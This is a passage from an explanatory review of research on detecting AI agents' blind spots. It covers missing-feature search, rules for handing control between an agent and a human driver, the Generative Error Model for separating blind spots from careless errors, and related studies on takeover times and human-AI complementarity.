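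Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, names them and asks for further demonstrations with those features in mind. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations that followed such an explanation raised the score of the learned behaviour by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018. These changes are small, and the explanation always named the right feature, so the study tested whether the request helps, not whether the robot can detect the gap. Irrelevant features also vary widely, so the method needs a list of candidate features, from which a language model removes the irrelevant ones before the robot asks for demonstrations.

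### Where the list comes from when the agent is a deep network

The 2019 algorithm starts from a ready-made list of features, $F$. A deep network that acts on camera images has no such list, only pixels and millions of internal numbers. Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose a library of high-level features taken from deep models, such as a car detector, that developers could reuse across applications. Later work offers two ways to build such a library.

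A language model can propose the missing features, so the search doesn't need a fixed list to choose from. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), Peng, Li and colleagues give a language model a demonstration and the route the robot would have taken. The model generates one feature that explains the difference and writes code to compute it. The robot then learns how much weight to give the feature, and the process repeats until the two routes are close enough.

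They scored the resulting behaviour from 0 for the worst possible route to 1 for the best. When the goal moved to a new place, their method scored 0.99 to 1.00 in three grid worlds and 0.66 to 0.90 with a simulated arm that carried coffee. A reward learned directly from the full state scored 0.49 to 0.60 in the grid worlds and 0.35 to 0.40 with the arm. In these simulations, the system used the true features to decide when to stop, which it could not do with a real user. The method also works only where the language model identifies the same things as important as the person does.

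*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) relies on spoken-style corrections instead, on the grounds that demonstrations reveal the relevant features only indirectly. If someone tells the robot not to spill coffee on a laptop, a language model adds the laptop as a feature, widens it to all electronic devices and removes features that no longer matter. The 2019 algorithm cannot widen features in this way. It might discover that ambulances matter, but would not extend this to fire engines. Across seven grid-world scenarios, the new system scored between 0.91 and 1.00, while Peng and colleagues' method, which can only add features, scored as low as 0.59. The new system has trouble with personal or counterintuitive preferences, and with features that are hard to put into words.

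Both systems write code that computes features from data such as the positions of known objects. An expert therefore doesn't have to list the features, but another system must first recognise the objects. If the robot's vision system labels an ambulance as a van, the language model has no data from which to build an ambulance feature.

The other approach is to extract features from the network itself. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses the policy's internal numbers as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. They name a feature after a concept, such as "bowl grasped", if the concept is true nearly every time the feature is active, and they count the name as valid only if this also holds in new episodes. To test whether the policy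 acts on a feature, they fix it at a high value while the robot runs. In the OpenVLA policy, this moved the arm in the expected direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts.

Researchers disagree about how general such features are. Swann and colleagues found that fewer than one in 200 of OpenVLA's features were general, and that most responded only to particular scenes or episodes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this result to how the earlier study built and named its features. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) also cautions against assuming that a robot policy's features will separate cleanly into concepts.

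Even a clean dictionary would list only the features that the policy represents, so it would miss any that the network never formed. Ahmed and colleagues also fix their concepts in advance, and their system correctly identified the type of only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures.

Still, a dictionary could replace $F$. Fitting the 2019 regression to its features could show which ones predict human actions. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) does something similar for text by sorting a language model's features by whether they are associated with human preferences. Ahmed and colleagues' steering test could then show which of the predictive features the robot's policy ignores. None of these papers makes this comparison for a robot.

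The steering test would also be needed because a deep network may use features that it should ignore. The standard policy in *Deceptive Risk Minimization* failed when the table's colour was very different from those in training. Table colour is irrelevant to a person, so the regression would leave it out of $\hat F_h$, but the predictor needs it to predict this failure. The 2019 formula would keep it as part of $F_a$, but only if someone had found that the policy was using it.

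## Predicting the human's blind spots too, and deciding who acts

The 2018 method hands difficult states to an oracle whose answers are always acceptable. In their 2019 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues replaced the oracle with a helper that can also be wrong. They call the helper "the human", though it could be another program. In their driving example, the agent has practised around trucks in its simulator but ignores ambulances. The human recognises ambulances but isn't comfortable on a highway with large trucks, so demonstrates mainly on roads without them. A real road can have both trucks and ambulances, so the method predicts where the agent and the human are each likely to err and gives control to the one with the lower risk.

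Ramakrishnan's thesis, *Error discovery through human-AI collaboration* (2019), describes this as a problem of selective attention, in which the agent and the human both perceive a great deal but each acts on only some of it. The human's blind spots therefore have the same definition as the agent's, with the human's policy $\pi_h$ in place of $\pi_a$.

### Four labelling rules

Neither source of data shows directly who would be wrong in the real world. The simulator supplies Q-values but contains no human, and the demonstrations show a human but come without Q-values. To fill the gap in the simulator, the method uses $\hat\pi_h$, the regression that it fitted to the human's actions while searching for missing features. It then labels states by four rules:

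1. The agent gets a safe label in every simulated state, because the method assumes that it learned the best policy there.
2. The human gets a blind-spot label in a simulated state if the predicted human action loses more than a margin $\varepsilon$ in Q-value.
3. The agent gets a blind-spot label in a demonstrated state if its action differs from the human's and at least one missing feature is active.
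4. The human gets a blind-spot label in a demonstrated state if the two actions differ and no missing feature is active.

In all other cases the label is "safe". The loss in the second rule comes from the agent's own Q-values:

$$\Delta Q(s) = Q^{\pi_a}(s, \pi_a(\phi(s))) - Q^{\pi_a}(s, \hat\pi_h(\phi(s)))$$

Suppose that flashing lights are a missing feature. If the person pulls over for an ambulance where the agent would drive on, the feature is active, so the mismatch counts against the agent. If the person changes lanes on an empty road where the agent would stay in its lane, no missing feature is active, so the mismatch counts against the person.

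The method needs a way to settle such disagreements, because a disagreement alone is weak evidence about who is wrong. Teegavarapu and colleagues examined the corrections that eight people gave a simulated robot and found that the human's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of cases.

The fourth rule treats a random slip as a blind spot, although slips are not systematic. Ramakrishnan and colleagues do this so that slips affect the choice of who acts. Suppose that in ordinary states the agent is always right but the human errs at random 20 per cent of the time. If slips were not counted as blind spots, the predictors would classify both the human and the agent as safe. If each then had control half the time, 10 per cent of actions in those states would be needless errors.

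The published formula for a mismatch uses the predicted human action even in the demonstrations. A regression that always predicts the most likely action would miss an error that somebody makes one time in five. To catch such errors, the fourth rule needs the recorded actions, or predictions that reproduce the randomness in the person's behaviour.

### Estimating the real-world shares

Simulated states are easy to generate, but demonstrations are scarce. Suppose there are 10,000 simulated states, 20 per cent of them human blind spots, and 500 demonstrated states, 50 per cent of them agent blind spots. The combined data would contain 2,000 human blind spots and 250 agent blind spots. A classifier trained on them would learn that human blind spots are eight times as common, only because there are more simulated states.

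To avoid this, the method estimates three shares of the real world: agent blind spots $\alpha_a$, human blind spots $\alpha_h$, and states that both can handle, $\alpha_n$. It assumes that the simulator contains only human blind spots and safe states, that the demonstrations contain only agent blind spots and safe states, and that the proportions within each source are realistic. If $\alpha_h^{sim}$ is the share of simulated states with a blind-spot label for the human, and $\alpha_a^{demo}$ the share of demonstrated states with one for the agent, then

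$$\alpha_h^{sim} = \frac{\alpha_h}{\alpha_h + \alpha_n} \qquad \alpha_a^{demo} = \frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_a + \alpha_n} \qquad \alpha_a + \alpha_h + \alpha_n = 1$$

With the numbers above, the first equation gives one human blind spot for every four safe states (20 to 80), and the second gives one agent blind spot for every safe state (50 to 50). Agent blind spots, human blind spots and safe states are therefore in the ratio 1 : 0.25 : 1. Dividing each by the total of 2.25 gives shares of 44, 11 and 44 per cent.

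The answer depends heavily on how the demonstrations were collected. Suppose the demonstrator had gone looking for ambulances, and only 5 per cent of states on a normal drive would be agent blind spots, instead of 50. The true shares would then be 4 per cent agent, 19 per cent human and 77 per cent neither. The estimate for the agent would be eleven times too high, and the human would get control too often. A developer who wants to learn about rare dangers has good reason to seek them out, but would then need another source, such as traffic records, to estimate how often they occur.

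The simulated proportions may be unrealistic too. The data include every state the agent visited in training, and an agent that is still learning gets into situations a competent driver would avoid. If it often drove too close to trucks early on, the data would overstate how often drivers get that close.

### Two predictors and a hand-off rule

Ramakrishnan and colleagues oversample the labelled states until they match the estimated shares, whereas the 2018 method made the two classes equal in size. They then train two random forests on the agent's own features plus the missing ones. One forest estimates the probability $p_a$ that a state is a blind spot for the agent, and the other the probability $p_h$ that it is one for the human. In each real-world state,

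$$\text{who acts} = \begin{cases} \text{agent} & \text{if } p_a \le p_h \\ \text{human} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rule needs no alarm threshold, and the agent acts when there is a tie. It resembles the best possible rule for a classifier that can pass a case to a person. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains that, if all errors are equally bad, the classifier should pass the case on when the person's chance of being right exceeds its confidence in its best answer. The paper also raises the question of how a person could beat an ideal predictor. With blind spots, this can happen because the person uses information that the agent ignores.

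Some driving errors are more serious than others, but the rule can't account for this because its labels, like those in the 2018 method, don't record severity. If the agent has a 10 per cent risk of a collision and the human has a 20 per cent risk of a clumsy lane change, the rule leaves the agent in control. The rule also ignores whether the lower risk is acceptable, so the agent stays in control even if its risk is 80 per cent and the human's is 90 per cent.

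Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose a simple rule because they wanted to test the predictors. They mention alternatives, such as letting the agent act whenever it can or keeping the number of hand-offs low.

### Results in the two games

The experiments used the versions of Catcher and the driving game in which agent and human each ignore something that matters. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared their method with the agent alone, the human alone and an "optimal" hand-off, in which a separate Q-learner chose between the agent's action and the human's. They trained this Q-learner in the real version of each game, using real rewards that the blind-spot method never received.

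One experiment raised the share of agent blind spots while keeping the total share of blind spots constant. In Catcher, the method earned almost as much as the optimal hand-off, and far more than the agent or the human alone. It also gave the agent control more often than the optimal hand-off did, because it gave the human control only where a missing feature suggested the agent would err.

The method also did about as well as the optimal hand-off in the driving game, but the reward fell as agent blind spots became more common. With too many ambulances nearby, there may be no safe action for either driver, and then even a perfect prediction of who will err can't prevent a loss.

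The method matched the optimal hand-off only when it had enough demonstrations. It uses them to find the missing features, predict the human's actions and label the agent's blind spots, so a shortage is likely to weaken all three steps.

Another experiment added random errors to the human's actions in the driving game. The method's reward fell but stayed above that of every comparison, including the "optimal" hand-off. That baseline had learned when to hand over to a human who made no random errors, so it kept handing over even though the human had become less reliable. The blind-spot method had learned to choose the agent wherever both could act. The result shows that the method can handle a careless human, but not that it can beat an optimal policy, because a Q-learner trained with that human should do at least as well, given enough experience.

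### Situations that neither can handle

The three equations don't cover states that are blind spots for both the agent and the human, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues say. In their driving example, such a state could have a truck in one lane and an ambulance in another, because the agent has learned nothing about ambulances and the simulated human nothing about trucks. Both forests might well predict a high risk, but the rule would still choose whichever of the two had the lower risk. Slowing down when both risks are high would be a sensible third option.

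Studies of people and language models suggest that shared errors can be common. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a statement deceptive. Three people voted on each item. The people alone were right on 12.7 per cent of items, and the model alone on 15.5 per cent. Both were wrong on 22 per cent, so someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right 78.0 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13 per cent of items.

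The 22 per cent is not an estimate for driving, because Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, and the people were not specialists. Language models could also pick up some human errors from the human writing they learn from, while an agent trained by trial and error in a simulator has no such source of human errors. But *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's errors were also positively correlated with those of language models in forecasting, and that prompting the models to reason differently from people mostly failed to change this.

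The 2019 method allows the helper to be a person or a second program. The program may be the worse helper, because two programs trained in similar simulators would probably share more blind spots than a program and a person. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the correlation between errors was 0.60 for two models from different companies, compared with 0.41 for people and models.

Even when people and the model make different errors, someone has to decide whose answer to use. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested rules much like the 2019 hand-off, using answers from a language model and more than 420 people. One of the two best rules passed a question to the people only if the model's confidence was below a threshold and no higher than theirs. This rule gave the right answer 69.3 per cent of the time, against 68.9 per cent for the model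 alone, and the study was too small to distinguish the gain from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of items, and the model's confidence did little to identify those items.

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen after the results were known, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source in each pair.

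These results are stronger evidence against comparing confidence than against the 2019 forests, because confidence is a poor guide to blind spots, while the forests learn from disagreements and from features such as a nearby ambulance. But Shi and colleagues also trained models to choose a source from the question alone, and their methods as a whole still added little on average. The forests had an easier task in the two games, where a few features marked each side's blind spots exactly.

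A system can also learn from outcomes who can cope with which conditions. In *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems* (2023), a manager trained by reinforcement learning assigns control between a human and a machine in surroundings that can impair the senses of either or both. The team outperformed both the human and the machine working alone. Unlike the 2019 method, such a manager needs feedback on its decisions.

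### When a label counts against the wrong side

The labelling rules assume the agent has learned the best policy for its simulator. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues relaxed this assumption for the earlier method, the agent became more cautious because it treated every extra mismatch as a possible blind spot of its own. The 2019 rules would probably have the opposite effect. If a poorly trained agent differs from a competent human and no missing feature is active, the fourth rule counts the mismatch against the human. In simulation, the agent is safe by definition, and its inaccurate Q-values can make a better human action look like a loss. The agent would then keep control in states where the human is the better driver.

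A mistake in the search for missing features is similarly harmful. Suppose the search kept the siren but dropped the flashing lights, and a later demonstration includes an ambulance with only its lights on. The driver pulls over, the agent would drive on, and none of the features the search kept is active. The method therefore records that the driver made an error and the agent was safe, and the predictors learn to leave the agent in control when an ambulance has its lights on but no siren.

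The second rule can't tell a blind spot from a lack of data. If the demonstrations contain no trucks, the regression learns no weight for truck features, so it predicts that the human will drive as if trucks weren't there. In the simulator, driving that way near trucks loses a lot of Q-value, so the rule labels every such state a blind spot for the human. These labels were correct in the experiments because the simulated human had learned only in the world of the demonstrations and did ignore trucks. But a real person who met no trucks while demonstrating may still handle them well.

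Asking for a few demonstrations near trucks, in the simulator if necessary, would fix this. Without them, the method would hand control to the agent near trucks whether or not the person needed help. That does little harm if the agent is as good with trucks as the method assumes, but it inflates the estimated share of human blind spots.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect the method to err on the side of caution. Unsafe states are mostly a subset of the states where the agent or the human acts less than perfectly, so a predictor of disagreements should flag too many states rather than too few. This reasoning holds for detecting disagreements, but it gives no protection when the method labels the wrong one as having the blind spot, because flagging the human more often leaves the agent in control more often.

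### The time and cost of a hand-off

In the games, control passes from one step to the next without delay, but drivers need time to take over from an automated car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. In one collection of 520 cases, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average from the request to their first deliberate steering or braking, and the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but some need far longer than the average.

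At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds. A hand-off that begins when the ambulance is already close may come too late, so the forests would have to predict the risk of the states the car will reach several seconds later. Current cars can give much less warning. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), two cars alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane.

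Liang and colleagues point out that if a request comes much earlier, drivers may think it is a false alarm and ignore it. They propose giving each driver the time that driver is likely to need plus a buffer, adjusted to the situation.

Drivers can't be expected to spot the danger unprompted, either. In missions that Jiang and colleagues ran, human supervisors found it hard to divide their attention between the robot and a second task. They relied mainly on visible signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping, slowing down or going back over ground it had already explored. An agent in a blind spot gives no such sign, because it carries on as if nothing were wrong.

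Frequent switching is also tiring for people. The 2019 rule compares the risks afresh in every state, so control could pass back and forth whenever the two are nearly equal. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, count this as a cost. Over $L$ steps, the total cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} \left( C^{\text{road}}_t + C^{\text{control}}_t + C^{\text{switch}}_t \right)$$

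where $C^{\text{road}}_t$ is the cost of what happens on the road at step $t$, $C^{\text{control}}_t$ the cost of having the human or the machine in control, and $C^{\text{switch}}_t$ the cost of any switch between them. Suppose that the human would lower the cost on the road by 0.2 per step, that human control is otherwise free and that each switch costs 1. Handing over and back costs 2, so it is worthwhile only for stretches of more than 10 steps.

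Their algorithm learns from experience when to switch. They tested it on a simulated three-lane road with a machine that had trained without traffic and a simulated human who misjudged the penalty for each lane at random. The algorithm learned to leave the machine in control in light traffic and switch to the human in heavy traffic. They also proved that its total excess penalty over the best switching policy grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average excess per step shrinks towards zero.

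This approach doesn't need a list of missing features or an assumption about who is right in which data. But it learns by trying out switches in the environment where it will operate, and in the simulation it could make mistakes over 20,000 episodes. The 2019 method learns before the car goes on the road, which matters most when a single error can kill someone. The two could be combined by using the forests to provide a cautious starting policy and then correcting it with experience.

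Some of the hand-off problem had been studied before either method. In *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2016), Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein treat each transfer as a process that the system has to plan, and require that whoever is in control can always act competently. Their approach assumes good models of both the agent and the human, which the 2019 method tries to learn.

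The 2019 method and Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues' algorithm both assume that people drive the same way whether or not they have just taken over, which Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue. People may also pick up the agent's errors. In Shi and colleagues' study, groups who judged items without help were right on 36.7 per cent of the items the model got wrong. The figure was 20.6 per cent for groups who first saw a list of the model's suggested answers, although this was not a controlled comparison. A driver who has been following the agent's plan might likewise keep following it after taking over, and demonstrations by people driving alone would not show this.

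## Telling a blind spot from a careless error

The 2019 hand-off method counts a person's random slips as blind spots, because both are reasons to leave the agent in control. But preventing the next error requires knowing whether a blind spot or a slip caused the last one. If a cook puts sugar in the soup because the salt and sugar jars look identical, labels will solve the problem, but they will do little if the jars were already labelled and the cook was in a hurry.

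*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Generative Error Model (GEM) to separate blind spots from careless errors. An observer watches an actor, which can be a person, a robot or a program, and infers which features of the situation the actor can't see. GEM treats errors the actor makes despite a correct view, for example through carelessness or lack of practice, as execution noise. The observer, who knows better than the actor, infers the actor's blind spots, whereas in the earlier methods an agent learned about its own blind spots from someone who knew better.

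The researchers recommend new sensors or cues to address blind spots, and training, reminders or support for the person's attention to address execution noise. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that training cannot eliminate slips, such as pressing the wrong button, or lapses, such as forgetting a step, because well-trained people make them in familiar tasks, but that better design can make them rarer. Training is the remedy when somebody does not know how to do the task correctly. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, guidance from the Irish regulator, HSA, also lists checklists, reminders and fewer interruptions as remedies for slips and lapses. A finding of "execution noise" therefore rules out a new sensor but leaves several other remedies possible.

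### How the model works

The observer has to know a lot: the true state, the optimal policy, and which actions are acceptable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of an AI pilot in a simulator, where a human observer can see every feature and the pilot only some. GEM then assumes that each action comes about in four steps:

1. A list of zeros and ones, $\mathbf{b}$, has a 1 for every feature that the actor can't see. It stays the same throughout.
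2. The actor observes the true state without those features.
3. The actor fills the gaps with assumptions, which gives an assumed state $s$.
4. With probability $1-\eta$ the actor takes the best action for the assumed state, and with probability $\eta$ a random one. The noise rate $\eta$ can take values from 1 to 40 per cent.

Let $a_i$ be the $i$-th recorded action and $o_i$ what remains of the true state once $\mathbf{b}$ has hidden its features. Given the data $D$, the probability of a particular list and noise rate is

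$$P(\mathbf{b}, \eta \mid D) \;\propto\; P(\mathbf{b})\,P(\eta) \prod_i \sum_{s} P(s \mid o_i)\; \pi^{*}(a_i \mid s, \eta)$$

The first two factors are the priors, which describe how plausible the list and the noise rate were before any data were observed. The sum covers everything the actor might have assumed and accounts for how likely the recorded action would be under each assumption. The error labels do not appear in the formula because, once the observer knows the true state and the action, a label adds no information about what the actor could see.

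In a small problem, the observer can calculate this exactly by working out the right-hand side for every combination of $\mathbf{b}$ and $\eta$ and dividing each result by the total. Larger problems have too many combinations, so GEM uses collapsed Gibbs sampling. The algorithm starts with a guess at both unknowns. It draws a new $\mathbf{b}$ at random, favouring lists that fit the data well at the current noise rate, then draws a new $\eta$ that fits the current list, and repeats. The share of draws in which a combination comes up estimates its probability. "Collapsed" means the algorithm sums over the actor's observations and assumptions instead of drawing them, because they depend so closely on $\mathbf{b}$ that drawing each in turn would barely change the values.

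### A colour-blind agent

In the first test, an agent moved around a ten-by-ten grid that contained one object. It was supposed to collect a green object and avoid a red one, but it couldn't see colour and assumed that every object was green.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the agent has four possible moves, one of which is best, and a noise rate of 10 per cent. It then makes the best move for its assumed state with probability 0.925 (0.9 plus a quarter of 0.1) and each other move with probability 0.025. The observer compares two hypotheses and gives colour-blindness a prior of 10 per cent.

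| Observed move | Probability if colour-blind | Probability if it sees colour |
|---|---|---|
| Towards a green object | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Towards a red object | 0.925 | 0.025 |
| Away from a red object | 0.025 | 0.925 |

A move towards a green object is uninformative, because both hypotheses predict it equally well. After one move towards a red object, the probability of colour-blindness is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.925}{0.1 \times 0.925 + 0.9 \times 0.025} \approx 0.80$$

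A second such move raises the probability of a blind spot to 99 per cent. But this depends on the noise rate. If an agent that sees colour had a noise rate of 40 per cent, it would make each wrong move with probability 0.1, and one move towards a red object would leave a blind spot and a careless error about equally likely.

In the experiment, the state consisted of the object's colour and the horizontal and vertical distances to it, and the agent acted at random 10 per cent of the time. After 100 data points, GEM assigned an average probability of 70 per cent, over 100 runs, to the correct answer, that only colour was hidden. It also inferred that the agent acted as if the object were green with a probability of about 80 per cent. GEM can't distinguish an agent that is 80 per cent sure every time from one that assumes green in eight cases out of ten.

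The noise estimate was much worse, at 40 per cent instead of 10. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that a higher rate makes errors easier to generate, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a higher rate also predicts errors that never happened. With four moves, 100 actions should contain about 30 stray moves at a noise rate of 40 per cent, but only seven or eight at 10 per cent. The estimate was also the highest rate that GEM allowed, so the noise term may have been absorbing some other mismatch, such as a difference between the agent's learned policy and the one the observer considered optimal.

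Estimating the noise rate helped even when the estimate was poor. The researchers compared GEM with a version that fixed the rate at 1 per cent, using an agent that acted at random 30 per cent of the time. A 1 per cent rate makes stray moves almost impossible, so the fixed version attributed them to blind spots that the agent didn't have. GEM could attribute them to noise, and it recovered the true list of blind spots.

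### Salt and sugar

The second test involved real people in a mock kitchen. They had two minutes to memorise a menu of three dishes, then made 25 dishes to order, with a one-minute look at the menu after every five. The recipes included both salt and sugar, but nothing in the kitchen showed which was which. At each step a person either picked one of 14 ingredients or served the dish. It was an error to pick an ingredient that did not belong in the dish or to serve a dish with an ingredient missing.

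The researchers recorded 2,420 actions, of which about 24 per cent were errors. Salt and sugar mix-ups accounted for 7.23 per cent of the actions, and other errors, such as forgotten ingredients, for 16.78 per cent. So GEM had to find a blind spot that accounted for fewer than a third of the errors.

The state had 22 features, which allows about four million lists of hidden features. The researchers considered only the 14 ingredient locations and at most three hidden ones, which leaves 470 lists. The right answer was the locations of the salt and the sugar. GEM analysed each person separately and identified exactly these two about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for a random guess. It also inferred that people most often mistook the salt for sugar.

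That is far better than chance, but GEM still gave the wrong list for most people. The score may understate how useful the model is, since a list with the salt and not the sugar counts as a complete failure even though it would lead someone to the right shelf. On the other hand, the researchers made the search easier by ruling out most lists in advance. They also report no session with labelled jars, so the study doesn't show how often GEM would find a blind spot in people who have none.

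The version with noise fixed at 1 per cent did very badly here too, again because it attributed careless errors to extra blind spots. A version fixed at 20 per cent, close to the true average, did about as well as GEM. GEM is still useful because it doesn't need to be given the noise rate, which nobody would know beforehand in practice.

### When two explanations fit equally well

Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the same data can fit either a blind spot with little noise or a lot of noise with no blind spot. Suppose a cook chooses between a salt jar and a sugar jar and gets it wrong 20 per cent of the time. The cook might be unable to tell the jars apart but remember their positions correctly 80 per cent of the time. Or the cook might be able to tell them apart but grab a jar at random 40 per cent of the time, and half of those grabs are wrong. Both explanations give every choice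 the same probability, so observing more choices between these two jars wouldn't show which explanation is right.

The cook's choices between other jars can help distinguish the two causes. A careless cook should make errors just as often between two jars that look nothing alike. Twenty correct choices in a row between such jars have a probability of 1 per cent for the careless cook, and are certain for one whose only problem is salt and sugar. GEM can separate the two causes only through such comparisons, which rely on the noise rate being the same everywhere. HSE stresses that human failure is not random and depends on conditions such as distraction, time pressure and workload. If the cook always adds salt and sugar last, while rushing to serve, careless errors will be concentrated on the same two jars as errors from a blind spot.

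The researchers address this with strong priors, which favour the most plausible explanation when the data fit more than one. In the two-jar example, though, the prior alone determines the conclusion. An observer who starts out 90 per cent sure that the cook is careless will still be 90 per cent sure after a million choices. A strong prior is useful if it comes from measurement, such as the same cook's error rate with clearly labelled jars, but if it is only a hunch, the model's conclusion will just repeat it.

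The kitchen results also suggest that a better prior on the average noise rate would have helped little, since GEM performed almost as well as the version that started with roughly the right rate. But noise rates varied between people, so a prior for each person might help more than one average for everyone.

Education researchers have long debated a similar problem. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, a popular model of learning, is used to infer whether a wrong answer means that a student lacks the skill or merely slipped. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, showed that under mild conditions the data single out one set of parameter values, contrary to earlier claims that different sets make identical predictions. They found that the real difficulty is that the best-fitting values can contradict what the parameters are supposed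 to mean, which can happen when students don't learn in the way the model assumes. GEM's estimate of 40 per cent noise looks like this kind of failure. *StanBKT* (2026), which describes software for fitting these models, supports the case for priors, noting that informative ones can reduce the problem and make estimates more stable.

How the data were collected may matter more. Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, studied a model with a separate forgetting rate for each topic. They recovered the true rates almost perfectly from simulated students whose practice schedule included rest periods and stretches on a single topic. With records of ordinary students, the estimated rates correlated strongly (0.83) with topic difficulty, but the correlation remained when the researchers scrambled the order of the answers, which should have destroyed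 any trace of forgetting. GEM needs a comparable check, such as running it on cooks with labelled jars.

The observer can also choose the situations in which to watch the agent. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that watching an agent in several well-chosen environments can remove ambiguity about its goals that remains after watching it in only one. In the kitchen, that could mean swapping the salt and sugar jars halfway through. A cook who relies on position would then get most choices wrong, while a careless cook who can tell the jars apart would do no worse than before.

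GEM avoids an even harder problem by assuming that the observer knows what the actor is trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's goals from its irrationality, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this. The goal is clear in a kitchen with set recipes, but if a home cook puts sugar in the soup because they like it sweet, GEM would have to treat their taste as a blind spot or as noise.

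### Other causes of error

Ramakrishnan and colleagues say that execution noise in GEM includes carelessness, limited training and a wrong understanding of how the world works, although only some of these produce random actions. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, had already modelled people who see the situation correctly but are wrong about what their actions will do. Their errors are consistent and even sensible given their beliefs. In a study with 12 people, this approach inferred their intentions more accurately than treating their errors as noise.

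How long an error lasts can help identify its cause. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who leaves home without their keys. If they turn back after one step, it was probably a slip, but if they get as far as the bus stop, they probably failed to plan ahead. GEM can't use this kind of evidence because it scores each action on its own. Alanqary and colleagues modelled mistaken goals, plans and actions separately, and in a maze game their model's estimates of an agent's goal correlated at 0.87 with those of human observers.

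Forgetting also leaves a pattern. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated people who had to look at an object, remember it and walk to the matching end of a maze. Those with poor memories went back to check, which a purely careless person would have no reason to do. The method used the simulated people's movements to estimate how quickly they forgot, and its average error fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps. In one run with a true forgetting rate of 0.4 per step, the method could not distinguish 0.4 from 0.6 for a while, because both rates lead to similar behaviour. The estimates also took longer to improve when behaviour was very random.

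The estimate then determined what kind of help the assistant gave. An assistant trained with this method mostly left people with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones where to go, since they would have forgotten a reminder at once. GEM would have represented the differences between these people only as different noise rates. But Zhu and colleagues specified in advance what form the forgetting took, which nobody knows for real people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that when researchers infer goals from behaviour, even a slightly wrong model of how people act can lead to very large errors. They did not study blind spots, but GEM also depends on a model of how people act.

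There is some evidence that a program can infer real people's false beliefs. Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2023), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, studied teams of three in a simulated rescue mission, where one player had a different legend for the markers on the rooms. The program used what the players saw and did to identify false beliefs, and it succeeded much more often than chance and about as well as human observers.

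### Testing the cause directly

An observer can rerun a program on the same case and supply the information that might be missing. If the error disappears, the program probably lacked that information. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) did this in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* with four models that answer questions about pictures. They first checked whether a model recognised, say, the actor in a photograph. If it did but still got the actor's year of birth wrong, they asked again using the actor's name. They then trained small classifiers to predict the type of failure before the model answered, and chose a remedy to match, such as repairing the image or supplying the fact. This raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points. Vo and colleagues caution that their labels record test results and do not prove what caused each error.

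Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, tested perception, memory, planning and decisions separately in three agents that follow spoken-style directions through buildings. Each test compared the agent's output with a reference output, produced using a route planner with the whole map and a separate model that labelled the objects in view. Correcting the agents with these reference outputs repaired 81 to 97 per cent of the failures. Like GEM, this method requires an observer who knows the right answer, but it can examine the agent's internal steps instead of working backwards from its actions.

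Such tests can also reveal a cause that GEM would misdiagnose. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents in simulated households, which sometimes acted as if they hadn't received an observation when they had. One agent was told there was a knife on the table, then went looking for one. From the actions alone, GEM would attribute this to the agent not seeing the knife and would recommend a better sensor, although the agent already had the information. In 100 cases of this kind, Wang and colleagues added a description of the true state to what the agent had been told, and it succeeded much more often. It also helped to have the agent predict the result of each action and compare the prediction with what it then observed, which needed no outside source of truth.

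## Failure predictors for cars and robots that learn from camera images

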